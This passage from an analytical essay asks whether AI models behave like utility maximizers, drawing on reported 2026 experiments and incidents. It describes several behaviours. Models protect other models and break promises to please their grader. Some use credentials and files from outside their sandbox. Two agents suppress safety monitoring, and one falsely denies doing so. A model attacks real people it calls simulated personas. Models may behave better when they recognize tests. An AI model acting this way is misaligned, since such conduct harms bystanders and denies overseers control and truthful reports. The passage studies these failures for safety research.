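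Fortune (2026) describes a later University of California experiment in which AI models acted to preserve other models. The agent's own goals explain this behaviour less well, because a utility maximizer has no reason to protect another system unless that serves its goal. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing a human pattern of protecting loved ones and even strangers, or that they are averse to harming other agents. The second explanation is compatible with maximizing utility, but the utility function would then include the welfare of other AI systems, which few versions of the shutdown argument assume. One could test for the usual instrumental motive by having the other model help with the first one's task in some runs and hinder it in others.

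### Siding with the grader

The clearest case of behaviour following a goal comes from an experiment that changed what models believed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to aim at the approval of its grader, the automatic process that scores its work in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims at approval behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developers want.

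To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set swaps these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The models were versions of o3 saved at different points in a single training run, which included no safety training.

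The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Changing the belief from honesty to completion multiplied the odds of promise-breaking by about 2 for the early version and nearly 70 for the late one. Without any of the documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded completion, so it seems to have behaved by default as if completion were rewarded.

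The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's. In the first trials they described only one party's preferences, and models tended to infer that everyone else agreed, so a model that wrote code in the style the grader liked might have been trying to please the user. The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. When they applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

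Højmark and colleagues also cite work in which Anthropic changed how Claude Fable 5 internally represented the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Unlike the probe results, this shows that the model was using the information about the grader.

This is good evidence that training can produce something like a goal, at least on tasks resembling those in training. It doesn't show that the goal is stable elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model might think about graders when writing code but not in ordinary conversation. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being retrained. Only the second would be goal protection of the kind Omohundro predicted. The effect may not be general, since vigji did not find a similar one in Olmo 3.

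### Reaching outside the sandbox

A utility maximizer uses any resource that helps with its task unless something else it values counts against doing so. Developers look for this behavior in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and counted how often its Claude models used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

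The behaviour did not rise with capability, which counts against any forecast that more capable models will seek more resources whatever their developers do. It is weaker evidence against Turner and Tadepalli's speculation that better training methods make power-seeking more common, because Anthropic was also trying to make its models behave better. Greater capability could have raised the rate while other training lowered it by more. Comparing versions of equal ability with different amounts of safety training would separate the two effects.

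Another possible cause is persistence. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about distances between points, and then saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, OpenAI had trained the model to work alone for long periods without giving up, and the model was just as persistent when it met the limits of its sandbox. The company paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, and restored access under monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw an extreme case when it accidentally gave a model an impossible task. AISI reports that the model kept trying to cheat, and even used an outside service to try to reach the systems that ran the test.

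Persistence is closer to power-seeking than it sounds, because an agent that keeps trying until it gets past whatever blocks its task is doing much of what the chess robot does. But persistence doesn't imply planning for later tasks. A persistent agent takes a password because it needs it now, while a utility maximizer with long-term goals also takes one that might be useful next month. Researchers could test for such planning by leaving useful credentials within reach of a model that can finish its present task without them.

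### Weakened monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that had weakened its safety monitoring during routine engineering work. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, explains that one agent had instructions not to post messages while it searched a workplace chat. It first decided that the rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts, then reversed that decision and had them suppressed. The other agent dropped the monitor while copying part of a system from existing code, although another agent had told it never to do so. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent denied doing so.

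A utility maximizer that expects monitoring to hinder it has a reason to disable it. But both agents also had an instruction that they could interpret loosely as permitting what they did. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be benign over-persistence and said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The false denial is harder to explain as persistence, though an agent that had lost track of its own changes could deny them without meaning to deceive.

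OpenAI plans to use paired evaluations to find out whether its agents tend to evade monitoring in particular or just don't understand why it matters. One could give an agent the same job with either a safety monitor or an equally inconvenient spelling check in the way. If it removes each in 20% of runs, it has no special tendency to avoid oversight. If it removes the monitor in 20% of runs but the spelling check in only 5%, inconvenience alone doesn't explain the difference of 15 percentage points. OpenAI also plans to restart agents many times from the same point, which would show whether a decision was typical or a rare accident, and to examine the network's internal activity.

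### Stated judgement and action

AISI's own testing produced a more serious incident in July 2026. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to attack people unconnected to the exercise, whom it called "personas".

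Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether the model attacked because it believed these people were simulated. When a task grows too long for the model to read at once, it works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They then either asked the model about its situation or let it continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

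After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear for three models.

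An expected-utility maximizer acts on its beliefs. Suppose finishing the challenge has utility 10 and harming a real person has utility −100. If the agent thinks the target is real with probability q, attacking has expected utility 10 − 100q, so it should attack only if q is below 10%. Mythos 5's answers suggest that its q was well above 10%. One could still describe the model as a utility maximizer by supposing that it gave no weight to harm, but then it would attack regardless of the evidence and would not need to decide that its targets were simulated.

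Järviniemi and colleagues favour a different explanation, motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that its target was an AI because the target's project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though a person who uses such an assistant would have one too. The researchers listed 15 such bad arguments, all of which supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. In expected utility theory, an agent estimates q from the evidence and only then considers what it wants. If wanting to finish the task lowers q, the model's desires affect its choice twice, first through q and then through its utilities.

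Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any written reasoning about real harm. So a model may be able to identify an act as harmful when asked, yet not use that information when it acts. A theorist who predicts a system's actions from its answers to questions assumes that the same beliefs and preferences guide both. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

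### Tests as causal idealizations

All these experiments simplify the situation rather than the theory, which makes them causal idealizations in McMullin's sense. Galileo rolled balls down a gentle slope so that they moved slowly enough to time, and he could extend the result to free fall by gradually making the slope steeper. A shutdown test similarly isolates one conflict by removing most of what surrounds an agent at work, such as colleagues, earlier conversations and other tasks. To extend the result to ordinary work, researchers would need to restore these things gradually and see whether the agent's rate of resistance changes.

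They also need to know how often the isolated situation occurs. Suppose a model takes an unwanted shortcut in 40% of the situations that invite one, and one response in 10,000 comes from such a situation. It will then take the shortcut in 0.004% of its responses, or about 400 times in ten million. A developer who saw only the 40% figure would be much more alarmed than one who saw only the 0.004% figure, though both describe the same tendency.

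Records of actual use therefore can't be compared directly with test results. Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos 5.1 responses it monitored, and judged that they were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at any goal of the model's own. That judgment about motive agrees with the shutdown experiments, but the measured rate depends on how many such actions the monitor catches. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

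Real use also reveals behaviour that no test designer thought of. OpenAI concedes that test conditions will never perfectly match real ones, and recommends following tests with a limited release in which staff can step in or withdraw the model. What staff observe in such a release applies directly to real use, but other factors aren't held constant, so its causes are harder to identify.

### When a model recognizes the test

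Unlike a ball rolling down a slope, language models can often tell that they are in an experiment, and may act differently as a result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test scenarios, and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes half of them, it misbehaves in 6% of the rest. If it recognizes 90%, it misbehaves in 30% of the rest, and if it recognizes 96%, it misbehaves in 75% of the rest. These figures are a worst case and don't apply directly to Mythos 5.2, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without being sure of it or acting on it. But when a model recognizes nearly all tests, a low rate of misbehaviour is by itself weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognize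 one.

A narrower measure counts only cases where recognition seems to have affected the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

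It isn't obvious whether suspecting a test makes a model behave better or worse. In the maths experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in a third of its non-compliant attempts. When it was warned in advance to comply, it had far fewer non-compliant attempts, but it raised this possibility in 89% of them. Suspecting a test may have made it resist more, by leading it to treat getting round the shutdown as the puzzle. Among the Claude models in AISI's investigation, by contrast, suspecting an alignment test generally led to better behaviour.

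This affects how to interpret the improvement in newer models. Opus 5.5 never attacked in AISI's reconstruction of the July incident, but its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the difference. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the reconstruction because it recognized the simulation too often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behave as they do because of better training or because they recognize tests. The same doubt applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test.

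Researchers can try to make tests more realistic, or compare how a model behaves when it believes a situation is real with how it behaves when it believes the opposite. Telling the model in the prompt what to believe may reveal the test. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognized a stated conflict between grader and user as a trap, and chose the user because they expected a grader to reward that. This is one reason they changed the models' beliefs through training instead. They suggest using the same method to study other tendencies that would otherwise be hidden when models recognize a test.

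A model can also be wrong about whether it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during exercises. The models had been told that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. During ordinary use, some models also say that they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.
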